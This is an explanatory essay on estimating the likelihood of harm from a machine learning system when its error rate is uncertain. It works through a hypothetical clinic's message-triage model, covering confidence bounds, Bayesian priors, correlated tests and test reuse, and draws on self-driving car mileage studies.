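# Measuring the likelihood of harm from a machine learning system when its error rates are uncertain

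## What likelihood of harm means for a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Hospitals, airlines and banks use such systems to make decisions or to help people make them. Some of the systems' mistakes hurt people, so anyone deciding whether to use one wants to know how severe the possible harm is and how likely. Doctors or engineers can often describe the severity in advance. The likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the system errs, which nobody knows exactly.

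The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), an international standard for manufacturers, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words. Training slides from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, define severity as a measure of the possible consequences of a hazard.

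"Risk" has a second meaning that causes confusion. General standards on AI define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO (2026), in draft guidance on machine learning in medical devices, considers that meaning useful for managing a business but different from the one used in healthcare. For example, a late product launch is a business risk even if it doesn't harm patients. "Likelihood" also has a broad meaning. ERA's *Likelihood*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. It defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether people measure or judge it, and whether they express it in words, as a probability, or as a frequency over a period. But a probability and a yearly frequency are different quantities, and confusing them can make the same system look safe or dangerous.

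Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough to pass some threshold. They exclude spam filters because they regard any hurt that might eventually follow from blocking an important email as delayed and hypothetical. That reasoning does not extend to systems that sort messages from patients.

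### A clinic that sorts its messages

In a hypothetical example, a clinic receives 200,000 messages a year, of which 10,000 describe emergencies. A model reads each message as it arrives and must flag the emergencies so that a nurse sees them at once. Messages it does not flag wait in an ordinary queue. The setting is realistic. According to *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of such systems, models have to sort patients' messages because staff cannot read them all in time, and the messages are short, informal and full of errors.

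The developers tested the model on 3,000 independently sampled emergencies, and it missed none. A missed emergency causes severe harm, such as death or lasting disability, with a probability of roughly 0.1, though anything from 0.02 to 0.3 is plausible. The clinic will accept at most one miss per 1,000 emergencies.

Reliability engineers use the word "demand" for one occasion on which a system must give a correct output. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the term to chatbots and other language models. For these systems, the assessor has to decide what counts as one demand before measuring anything. It may be a single question and its answer, or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. In the clinic, a demand is one emergency message. The error rate is the long-run share of demands on which the model makes a given kind of error,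 here a miss.

This rate excludes the 190,000 ordinary messages. Including them would be a mistake, because a model that flagged nothing would classify 95% of the clinic's messages correctly while missing every emergency. False alarms are a separate kind of error with their own rate.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a miss. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the procedure for recognising it, because a reviewer can overlook a failure or mark an acceptable answer as wrong. At the clinic, two doctors may disagree about whether a message describing mild chest pain was an emergency.

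### Why a model that never changes its answer still has an error rate

Many models stay fixed after training. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, that if such a model gets an input wrong once, it will get the same input wrong every time. The model therefore either handles a given message to the clinic correctly or doesn't, so there seems to be nothing for a probability to describe.

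Chance comes in with the messages. Nobody knows which one will arrive next, and some kinds arrive far more often than others. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability that the next emergency message is exactly *x*, and let *w*(*x*) be 1 if the model misses *x* and 0 if it flags it. Then

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_{x} w(x)\,P(x)$$

where the sum runs over every emergency message that a patient might write. Pai and Zhao both give this formula in their own notation.

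Suppose the model misses emergencies in only two situations: when a patient having a stroke mentions only a numb hand, and when chest pain comes up in the last line of a long request for a repeat prescription. If 6 in 10,000 emergencies are of the first kind and 4 in 10,000 are of the second, the error rate is 10 in 10,000, exactly the clinic's limit. At a clinic with older patients, where the numb-hand messages are twice as common, the same model's error rate would be 16 in 10,000. An error rate therefore depends on both the model and its pattern of use, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real operation. Reliability engineers call this pattern the operational profile.

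A count of the things a system gets wrong is a poor guide to how often it goes wrong, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in some 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

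Many language models add another source of chance, because they choose each word partly at random and can answer the same message differently each time. The formula still works if *w*(*x*) is the probability of missing *x*, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. But *x* has to stand for the exact text, including its layout, because a model may be much more likely to miss one of two messages that a nurse would treat as identical. Zhao reports an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

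### From a missed message to an injured patient

Software seldom injures anyone directly. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) explains that the hazard is often wrong, late or missing information, and the injury comes from what people then do or fail to do. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) describes the model's failure as the start of a chain of events that technical, human and social defences can interrupt. At the clinic, a nurse may find the missed message in the ordinary queue, or the patient may give up waiting and phone.

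The path from error to harm is then a product of four factors:

$$\text{expected harms per year} = N \times p \times u \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of demands in a year, *p* is the error rate, *u* is the chance that no safeguard catches an error, and *h* is the chance that an uncaught error leads to harm. The clinic's figure of 0.1 is the product of *u* and *h*. The safeguards might miss 20% of errors and half of those might lead to harm, but many other pairs of values could also give 0.1.

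People who work on medical devices often split the path into two parts instead of four. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a thread on a professional forum, describes a convention in which P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. ISO defines a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. If the clinic decides that this situation begins when the model misses an emergency, P1 is the miss rate and P2 is 0.1. If it decides that the situation begins only after the nurse has also overlooked the message, *u* moves from P2 into P1. The product is the same either way, but a reader comparing two clinics' P1 figures needs to know when each clinic considers the hazardous situation to begin.

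The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. *u* is the chance that the safeguards fail for an emergency that the model has already missed, and such emergencies are not typical. If the model missed a stroke because it was vaguely described, a hurried nurse may well miss it too. A nurse who overlooks 5% of emergencies overall might overlook half of the ones the model misses, and a clinic that used 0.05 for *u* would then understate the harm tenfold.

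If the miss rate is at the clinic's limit of 0.001, the product is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one case of severe harm a year. The same risk looks much smaller when the clinic states it as the chance of severe harm from a single message. Emergencies make up 5% of messages, so this chance is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.000005.

| Event, at a miss rate of 0.001 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next message leads to severe harm | 0.000005 |
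| The next emergency leads to severe harm | 0.0001 |
| At least one severe harm in a year | about 63% |
| At least one severe harm in five years | about 99% |

The chance that all 10,000 emergencies in a year pass without severe harm is (1 − 0.0001) to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, which leaves the 63% chance of at least one. This assumes the harms occur independently. If they cluster, the average can stay at one a year while the chance of a year with none rises. Changing the rough figure of 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the chance of at least one severe harm in a year to about 18%, and changing it to 0.3 raises the chance to about 95%.

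None of the rows in the table is wrong, so a company that wants light regulation can pick an event with a low probability. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call this "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They observe that the probability of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during a year can be much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. They compare this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which might refer to the whole day, any given minute or a share of the area.

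Aviation deals with this by fixing the unit in advance and converting from there. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The limit for failures of minor severity is one per 1,000 flight hours. In the safety analysis, this limit leads to an allowed failure probability of 2 in 10,000 per flight for the sign detector, from which Pai derives the tolerable chance of missing a sign in a single camera image. The clinic's limit of one miss per 1,000 emergencies must be converted in the other direction before anyone can say whether it is strict. A patient may find a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per emergency worth accepting, but the clinic's managers have to expect one severe case a year, and a company that sells the same model to 100 such clinics has to expect 100 a year.

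### Chance and ignorance

Even if the clinic knew that the miss rate was exactly 0.001, it would not know how many emergencies the model would miss next year. The average is 10, but the number would vary with which messages happened to arrive, falling between 4 and 17 in about 97 years out of 100. This uncertainty from chance is called aleatory uncertainty, and it remains however much the clinic learns about the miss rate.

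The clinic does not know the miss rate. A model that misses 1 emergency in 10,000 would get through a test of 3,000 without a miss about 74% of the time, and a model that misses 1 in 3,000 would do so about 37% of the time, so the clean result is consistent with both rates. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the rate has a definite value but the clinic does not know it. More or better evidence can reduce this uncertainty.

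The difference affects the probability of harm even when the average is the same. The clinic that knows its miss rate to be 0.001 expects one severe harm a year, as does a clinic that thinks its rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. But the chance of at least one severe harm is 63% in the first clinic and 43% in the second, while the chance of three or more is 8% in the first and 16% in the second. The same unknown rate applies to all 10,000 emergencies, so uncertainty about it does not average out over the year as chance variation between emergencies tends to.

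Machine learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", disagree about where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data that more data of the same kind cannot reduce, but that measuring an extra feature can. If the clinic's message form asked for the patient's age, some messages that now look ambiguous would become clear. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or more features, and that the two terms are imprecise until someone states that resource. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the terms more strongly, arguing that researchers use them for several different concepts that need separate names.

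*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not due to chance will remain however much data is collected from normal operation, although a single observation of another kind would remove it. The clinic could easily be in a similar position. If its records contain only messages, collecting more messages would not reveal what happened to a patient who gave up waiting and went to a hospital elsewhere, but one phone call would.

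These disputes mostly concern uncertainty about single predictions. The distinction between chance and lack of knowledge is clear enough for the error rate of a fixed model under a fixed pattern of use, because the messages that arrive vary by chance, while the rate itself is a fixed value that we may not know. The warning about kinds of evidence still applies, because collecting more data does not always supply the missing knowledge.

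The two kinds of uncertainty reflect an old disagreement about what probability means. Some people treat a probability as a long-run frequency, so the miss rate is 0.001 if one emergency in a thousand goes unflagged over a long enough run. Others treat it as a degree of belief, which depends on a person's evidence and can differ between two reasonable people. The sentence "there is a 90% probability that the miss rate is below 0.001" makes sense only as a degree of belief, because the miss rate is a fixed number that either is or isn't below 0.001. Kaplan and Garrick's phrase "probability of frequency" combines the two meanings.

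The choice between a frequentist and a Bayesian interpretation of probability matters most after a test with no failures. Gasiola and colleagues write that a frequentist may assign probability 0 to an event that has never occurred in the data, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and ends up above 0. They worry that a company that reports only observed frequencies has a reason to collect little data. The contrast is somewhat unfair to frequentists, who have their own ways of bounding a rate after a test without failures, and Gasiola and colleagues mention the upper confidence bound as a cautious option. But the clinic should not conclude from an observed rate of 0 in 3,000 that the model will never miss an emergency.

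### Confidence in one answer and knowledge of the error rate

Many classifiers attach a score to each answer. The clinic's model might give one message a probability of 0.97 of being an emergency and another 0.02. Such a score does not measure how reliable the model is, because it concerns one message, while the error rate concerns all the emergencies that the clinic receives. Calling the score "confidence" adds to the confusion, because statisticians also speak of 95% confidence in a bound on an error rate. Zhao separates the two quantities that an assessor needs: the failure probability of the service and the assessor's confidence in a bound on that probability.

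A classifier can also report high confidence on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent predictive uncertainty, quotes an earlier conclusion that the spread of a classifier's output probabilities reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains why. Classifiers report low confidence near the boundary between two classes. This is sensible where there were plenty of training examples, because the boundary then runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there were no examples, the model's built-in assumptions determine where the boundary lies, and distance from it means little. An emergency described in a dialect that was absent from the training data can get a score of 0.01 and go into the ordinary queue.

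In principle, the clinic could estimate its error rate from the scores. If 2% of the messages with a score of 0.02 really were emergencies, and likewise for every other score, adding up the scores of all unflagged messages would give the expected number of misses. But the clinic's limit is 10 misses among roughly 190,000 unflagged messages, or 1 in 19,000. The scores would have to be accurate to that precision, and to check them the clinic would need a doctor's verdict on tens of thousands of messages.

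### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

In much of machine learning, a developer chooses a loss function, which assigns a loss to each wrong prediction, and trains the model to keep the average loss low. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that this is not always enough. Following the engineering literature, they define safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk in their sense is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. They acknowledge that some decision theorists would express this ignorance as a probability too, but they keep it separate from risk.

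Their reason is that harm often comes from unexpected conditions. They point to training data from a different population than the one the system will serve, and to rare kinds of input with no examples. They also mention that a system meets only a limited number of cases in operation, so its actual record can be much worse than its average. This last problem is due to chance rather than ignorance, as defined above.

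One consequence of Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition is open to dispute. Suppose the clinic has two models, one that missed 1 of 1,000 test emergencies and one that missed 100 of 100,000. The best estimate of the miss rate is 0.001 for both, but the second model is safer under the definition because the clinic knows its rate much more precisely. Yet the extra 99,000 tests did not change how the model handles any message, and a patient whose message goes unread does not benefit from the clinic's better estimate.

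Habli's definition fits that objection better. Habli defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and epistemic uncertainty affects how confidently anyone can claim that a system is safe. The clinic should choose the second model under either definition, because the first model's true miss rate could easily be several times its estimate.

### Why the clinic does not know its miss rate

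The simplest reason is that 3,000 emergencies is a small sample. A model exactly at the clinic's limit would miss three of them on average, so zero misses is encouraging but not conclusive. More tests would reduce this uncertainty.

They would help much less if the emergencies in the test differed from those that patients will send, perhaps because the developers collected them in winter or from patients who write fluent English. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues more generally, with automated driving as its example, that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs for so complex a system, so a measured failure rate can only approximate the rate in operation.

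The reasoning from the test to the claim may also be mistaken. The developers believe they sampled the emergencies independently. If many of the 3,000 came from the same few hundred patients, the test provides less information than 3,000 independent emergencies would. Zhao gives the same warning about 2,000 observations that depend on one another. The doctors who picked out the emergencies may also have overlooked the same vaguely worded messages about strokes that the model overlooks. Those messages would then be missing from the test's emergencies, and would still be missing from a test ten times as large if the same doctors chose the messages.

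## Bounding the error rate from test results

The clinic's model missed none of 3,000 test emergencies, but its true miss rate may still be above 0. A test of 30 emergencies with no misses would also give an observed rate of 0, but it would be much weaker evidence of a low miss rate. In a test of 3,000 emergencies, the smallest observed rate above 0 is 1 in 3,000, so a model whose true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 will have an observed rate of either 0 or more than three times the true rate.

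It is more useful to ask how high the true miss rate could be before a clean test became surprising.

### An upper bound after a clean test

Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the test emergencies are independent. The model flags any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, so it flags all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 3,000 emergencies, this is 22% if the miss rate is 0.0005, 5% if it is 0.001 and 0.25% if it is 0.002. To get a bound, the assessor picks a small probability α and finds the miss rate at which a clean test would have exactly that probability:

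$$(1-p_U)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 3,000, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, *p*_U, is about 0.0010. If the true miss rate is above this bound, the probability of a test with no misses is less than 5%. With α = 0.01, the 99% bound is about 0.0015.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/*n*. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/*n*. Safety engineers also solve the formula for *n* to decide how long a test must be. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the road vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 sets the distance for a test drive without hazardous events at −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate.

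The clinic's limit is one miss per 1,000 emergencies. A test with no misses must include at least 2,995 emergencies to support that limit at 95% confidence. The developers' test included 3,000 emergencies and had no misses, so it supports the limit at 95% confidence but not at 99%.

One miss would have changed the result. The bound is then the miss rate at which the probability of no more than one miss is 5%:

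$$(1-p_U)^n + n\,p_U(1-p_U)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

For 3,000 emergencies the solution is about 0.0016. More misses add more terms of the same kind.

| Misses in 3,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Bayesian mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that extending a test after a miss is not allowed, because it raises the chance of accepting a bad system above α. If a clinic saw one miss and then tested the model on another 1,742 emergencies without a second, the bound for one miss in 4,742 would be 0.0010. But a model with a miss rate of exactly 0.001 would pass the original test 5% of the time, and 7.6% of the time with the option of a second stage. The clinic can use two stages if it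 plans them in advance and makes each one strict enough to keep the total chance of passing such a model at 5%.

The shortest test allows no misses, but many good models fail it. A model with a miss rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has a 78% chance of missing at least one of 3,000 emergencies. A clinic that doesn't want to reject such models needs a longer test that allows a few misses.

### The Bayesian calculation

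A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible miss rates before the test. The simplest choice is uniform and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the test result at each rate. After a clean test, the posterior distribution is therefore proportional to (1 − *p*)^3,000. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, it becomes

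$$f(p) = 3001\,(1-p)^{3000}$$

This is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3,001, and its mean is 1/3,002, or about 0.0003. In general, *k* misses in *n* tests give a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, and a mean of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Carmakers use the same calculation. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In the paper's simplified example, three sensors fail to detect a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, so their mean failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

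The posterior probability that the clinic's miss rate is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^3,001, or 95.0%. The confidence level is almost the same because its formula differs only in the exponent, which is 3,000 instead of 3,001. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found the same agreement for self-driving cars, where the distances needed under a uniform prior and under the classical method differed by exactly one mile.

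The agreement depends on the prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. With no misses in the clinic's test, it gives a mean miss rate of about 0.00017, half the earlier figure, and a 98.6% probability that the miss rate is below 0.001. The choice of prior would be nearly irrelevant if the test had found many misses. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures the conclusions are very sensitive to the prior, and that people often choose a convenient distribution whose assumptions they can't justify.

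For example, using the uniform prior, which may look neutral, means believing before the test that the model is as likely as not to miss more than half of all emergencies and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the clinic's limit. Nobody at the clinic believes that about a model its developers thought worth testing. An assessor who can defend only a few beliefs can instead use the least favourable prior consistent with them.

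### What 95% means for this model

The confidence bound describes the testing method. It means a model with a miss rate above 0.0010 would rarely complete such a test without a miss. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's miss rate is below 0.0010. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes classical confidence as a measure of how severely the test challenges an unreliable system.

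Suppose developers submit 1,000 models to the same kind of test. Of these, 950 have a miss rate of 0.0011, just over the limit of 0.0010, and 50 have a rate of 0.0001. About 35 of the 950 will pass without a miss, and so will about 37 of the 50. Nearly half of the models that pass are over the limit, even though each has a valid 95% bound of 0.0010. A clinic choosing among the models that passed would need to know how common models under the limit were among those submitted, and the test results alone don't show that.

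The posterior probability is about this particular model, so it answers the question most managers have in mind. But it is only as reliable as the prior. If the clinic knew that its model came from that group of 1,000, the right prior would put 95% on an error rate of 0.0011 and 5% on 0.0001. The clean test would then raise the probability of meeting the limit from 5% to about 51%. With a uniform prior, the same test gives a probability of 95%.

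A cautious assessor might report that the model missed 0 of 3,000 test emergencies, that the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.0010, and that the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.0003. At 10,000 emergencies a year, the observed rate corresponds to no misses, the upper bound to 10, and the posterior mean to about 3. Whether the clinic should act on the mean or the bound depends on the decision it has to make.

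### When test messages are related

These calculations assume that the emergency messages are independent of each other. Suppose the 3,000 messages came from 300 patients, ten from each. A patient who describes chest pain as "a bit of indigestion" probably does so in most of their ten messages. If the model handles that patient's wording correctly once, it will probably do so every time, so the later messages provide less evidence than the first.

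Survey statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of *m* messages whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.5 means that if the model misses one message from a patient, it has about a one in two chance of missing any other given message from that patient. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 5.5 and the 3,000 messages are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. The 95% bound rises from 0.0010 to 0.0055, more than five times the clinic's limit.

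The figure of 545 is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes variances and the test had no misses. If each patient has their own miss rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is 0.0034, still more than three times the limit. The original test met the limit so narrowly that even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the bound above it, to about 0.0011.

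The clinic can't estimate the correlation between misses from this test, because there were no misses to compare. It has to use a value from an earlier model that did miss some emergencies, or assume the worst case, in which all ten messages from a patient succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 300 independent cases, and the bound is 0.0099. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to sample one message per patient.

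Other kinds of dependence are harder to see in the records than clustering by patient. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined the case where an assessor only suspects that the tests are correlated. In their model, a system fails on any given demand with probability *x*, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The demands are independent if λ equals *x*, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The assessor doesn't know either number but has a few beliefs about them, such as 75% confidence that *x* is at most 1 in 100,000. From those beliefs and the test results, Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest probability the assessor could justify for the claim that *x* is below a required limit.

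If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each further success raises this probability. But if the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation and is sure that the system has at least some faults, a long enough run of successes lowers it. This is because a very long run without failures would be surprising even from a good system with a small failure rate, but not if the test cases all happened to be easy or the people checking the outputs were overlooking failures. As the run gets longer, these explanations become more plausible by comparison.

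A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the error rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% bound in one of their examples is 0.000047 if the assessor assumes independence. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, but would almost certainly pass them all if they were perfectly correlated. Passing every test therefore almost triples the odds of correlation relative to independence. This raises the probability of correlation to about 1%, the most that a 99% bound allows for higher error rates.

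The results are less pessimistic for a system simple enough that it may have no faults, such as some protection systems in nuclear reactors. A fault-free system would also pass every test, so more successes do raise the assessor's confidence, but only up to a limit. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure there are no faults and gives a 10% probability to positive correlation can never justify more than about 87.5% confidence. This does little to help the clinic, because nobody expects a language model to be free of faults.

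A few failures can help the assessor. If the system fails once and then succeeds many thousands of times, the tests can't be perfectly correlated, so the assessor's confidence can eventually approach 100%. However, this takes many more tests, and even more if the failures are consecutive.

These are worst cases, calculated from the most pessimistic beliefs that an assessor hasn't ruled out, and Salako and Zhao show that assuming independence does little harm in some situations. But the worst cases give the clinic a reason to look for evidence other than more successes. It could test the checking procedure directly by slipping a few emergencies that the model is known to miss into the set and seeing whether the reviewers notice.

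### When developers reuse a test

The bound also assumes that the developers chose the model before they saw the test results. Suppose they tried 20 versions on the same 3,000 emergencies, and each version has a miss rate of 0.001 but misses different kinds of message. Any one version has a 5% chance of having no misses in the test, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is about 64%. If the developers pick that version and report a 95% bound of 0.0010, they overstate their confidence, because the calculation treats it as the only version they tested.

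If the developers built all 20 versions before testing any of them, they can correct the bound by dividing α by 20, which gives 0.0025. The corrected bound is 0.0020, which is valid but twice the clinic's limit.

Tuning is worse, because each new version depends on the earlier results. Suppose an early version missed three test emergencies, all of them strokes in which the patient mentioned only a numb hand. The developers add those three messages to the training data, and the next version flags all 3,000 emergencies. It may have learned to recognise strokes from vague descriptions or only memorised those three messages, and the developers can't tell which by running the old test again. Correcting for the number of versions is no longer enough either, because the developers would have built different versions if the misses had been different.

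The clinic needs new messages to find out. Salako and Zhao write that when a nuclear protection system fails during testing, engineers usually take it offline, fix it, and start testing again with a new sequence of demands. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues similarly note that redesigning a self-driving car after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete.

Only 5% of the clinic's messages are emergencies, so building a new test set with another 3,000 would mean doctors reading about 60,000 messages. A developer who has gone through that once will want to reuse the set many times. The safest arrangement is to tune the system on one set of messages and have someone else keep a second set, which the developers never see, for a single test at the end.

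### Rates too low to test

Under the rule of three, lowering the upper limit on the error rate tenfold requires ten times as many error-free tests, so testing eventually becomes impractical. At 95% confidence, supporting a claim of at most one error in a million demands requires about 3 million demands without an error, and a claim of at most one in a billion requires about 3 billion.

The clinic sees 10,000 emergencies a year, so it would need 300 years to collect 3 million of them. A hundred similar clinics could do it together in three years, if the model never changed and never missed an emergency. One missed emergency would raise the number needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. To support an error rate of one in a billion, the hundred clinics would need 3,000 years without a miss. Engineers sometimes call such demanding requirements "ultra-high reliability", and Zhao, Salako and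 colleagues note that showing a system meets them by testing alone would take an infeasible amount of failure-free operation.

A company falls into what Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap" when it builds a complete vehicle first, then tries to demonstrate its safety by field testing alone, and finds that this would take a large fleet many years.

### The mileage of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human driving in the US led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation assumes that no deaths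 occur over that distance. Google presented 1.4 million miles of road tests to the US Congress as evidence, about a two-hundredth of the distance needed.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that the distances required for deaths and injuries ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive them. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a congressional subcommittee that there was no proven, practical way to determine the safety of autonomous vehicles before widespread use.

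By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. Those miles came from commercial service, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who were asking what a company could demonstrate before it put its cars into public use.

As Waymo's cars drove more miles, researchers could compare them with human drivers in more detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on crashes of automated driving systems, reports that at 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues could show that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. At 56.7 million, they could divide the crashes into eleven types and show which had become rarer. Injuries became measurable long before deaths because they are much more common. Kalra's testimony gives 78 injuries and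 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, a ratio of about 70 to 1.

The table shows some of Waymo's published comparisons for the full 271.3 million miles. The second column gives the number of crashes expected if average human drivers had driven the same distance in the same areas. The two figures for serious injuries follow from the published percentage and difference.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Statistically significant? |
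|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | Yes |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | Yes |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Fatal crash | not published | not published | Not enough miles |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference in serious injuries. For three observed events, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, far below 58. Chance could explain the difference in head-on crashes, because a fleet with an expected 13 such crashes could easily have 9.

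Waymo's confidence intervals account only for this kind of luck. They don't cover possible bias from Waymo making the comparison itself, or error in its estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. The 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, so if the latest release were worse than its predecessors, the average would take a long time to show it.

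An outside study with less data also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the narrative of each reported incident and kept the 64 crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The resulting crash rate was 0.32 times that of human drivers (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For non-fatal injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt, since about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty.

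Teoh and colleagues could not determine the risk to people outside cars. They found one crash with a pedestrian, for a ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19 (interval 0.38 to 3.69). These results are compatible with either a large improvement or a large deterioration. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists against an expected 65, which makes a deterioration much less likely, although the two studies define crashes differently and use different benchmarks.

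It is still unclear how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles. But at the human rate in their data, about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, only 1.1 would be expected over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Given that human rate, showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, half of what Waymo has now driven. One fatal crash, whoever was at fault, would raise that to about 215 million miles, and two would raise it to about 286 million, more than the fleet has covered. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has not yet driven enough miles in the areas where it operates for a statistically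 significant result.

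## Carrying a test result over to real use

The clinic's 95% upper bound of 0.0010 applies to emergencies like the ones in the developers' test, but the clinic needs a bound for the emergencies its own patients will send. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between a failure rate estimated from samples and the rate in operation.

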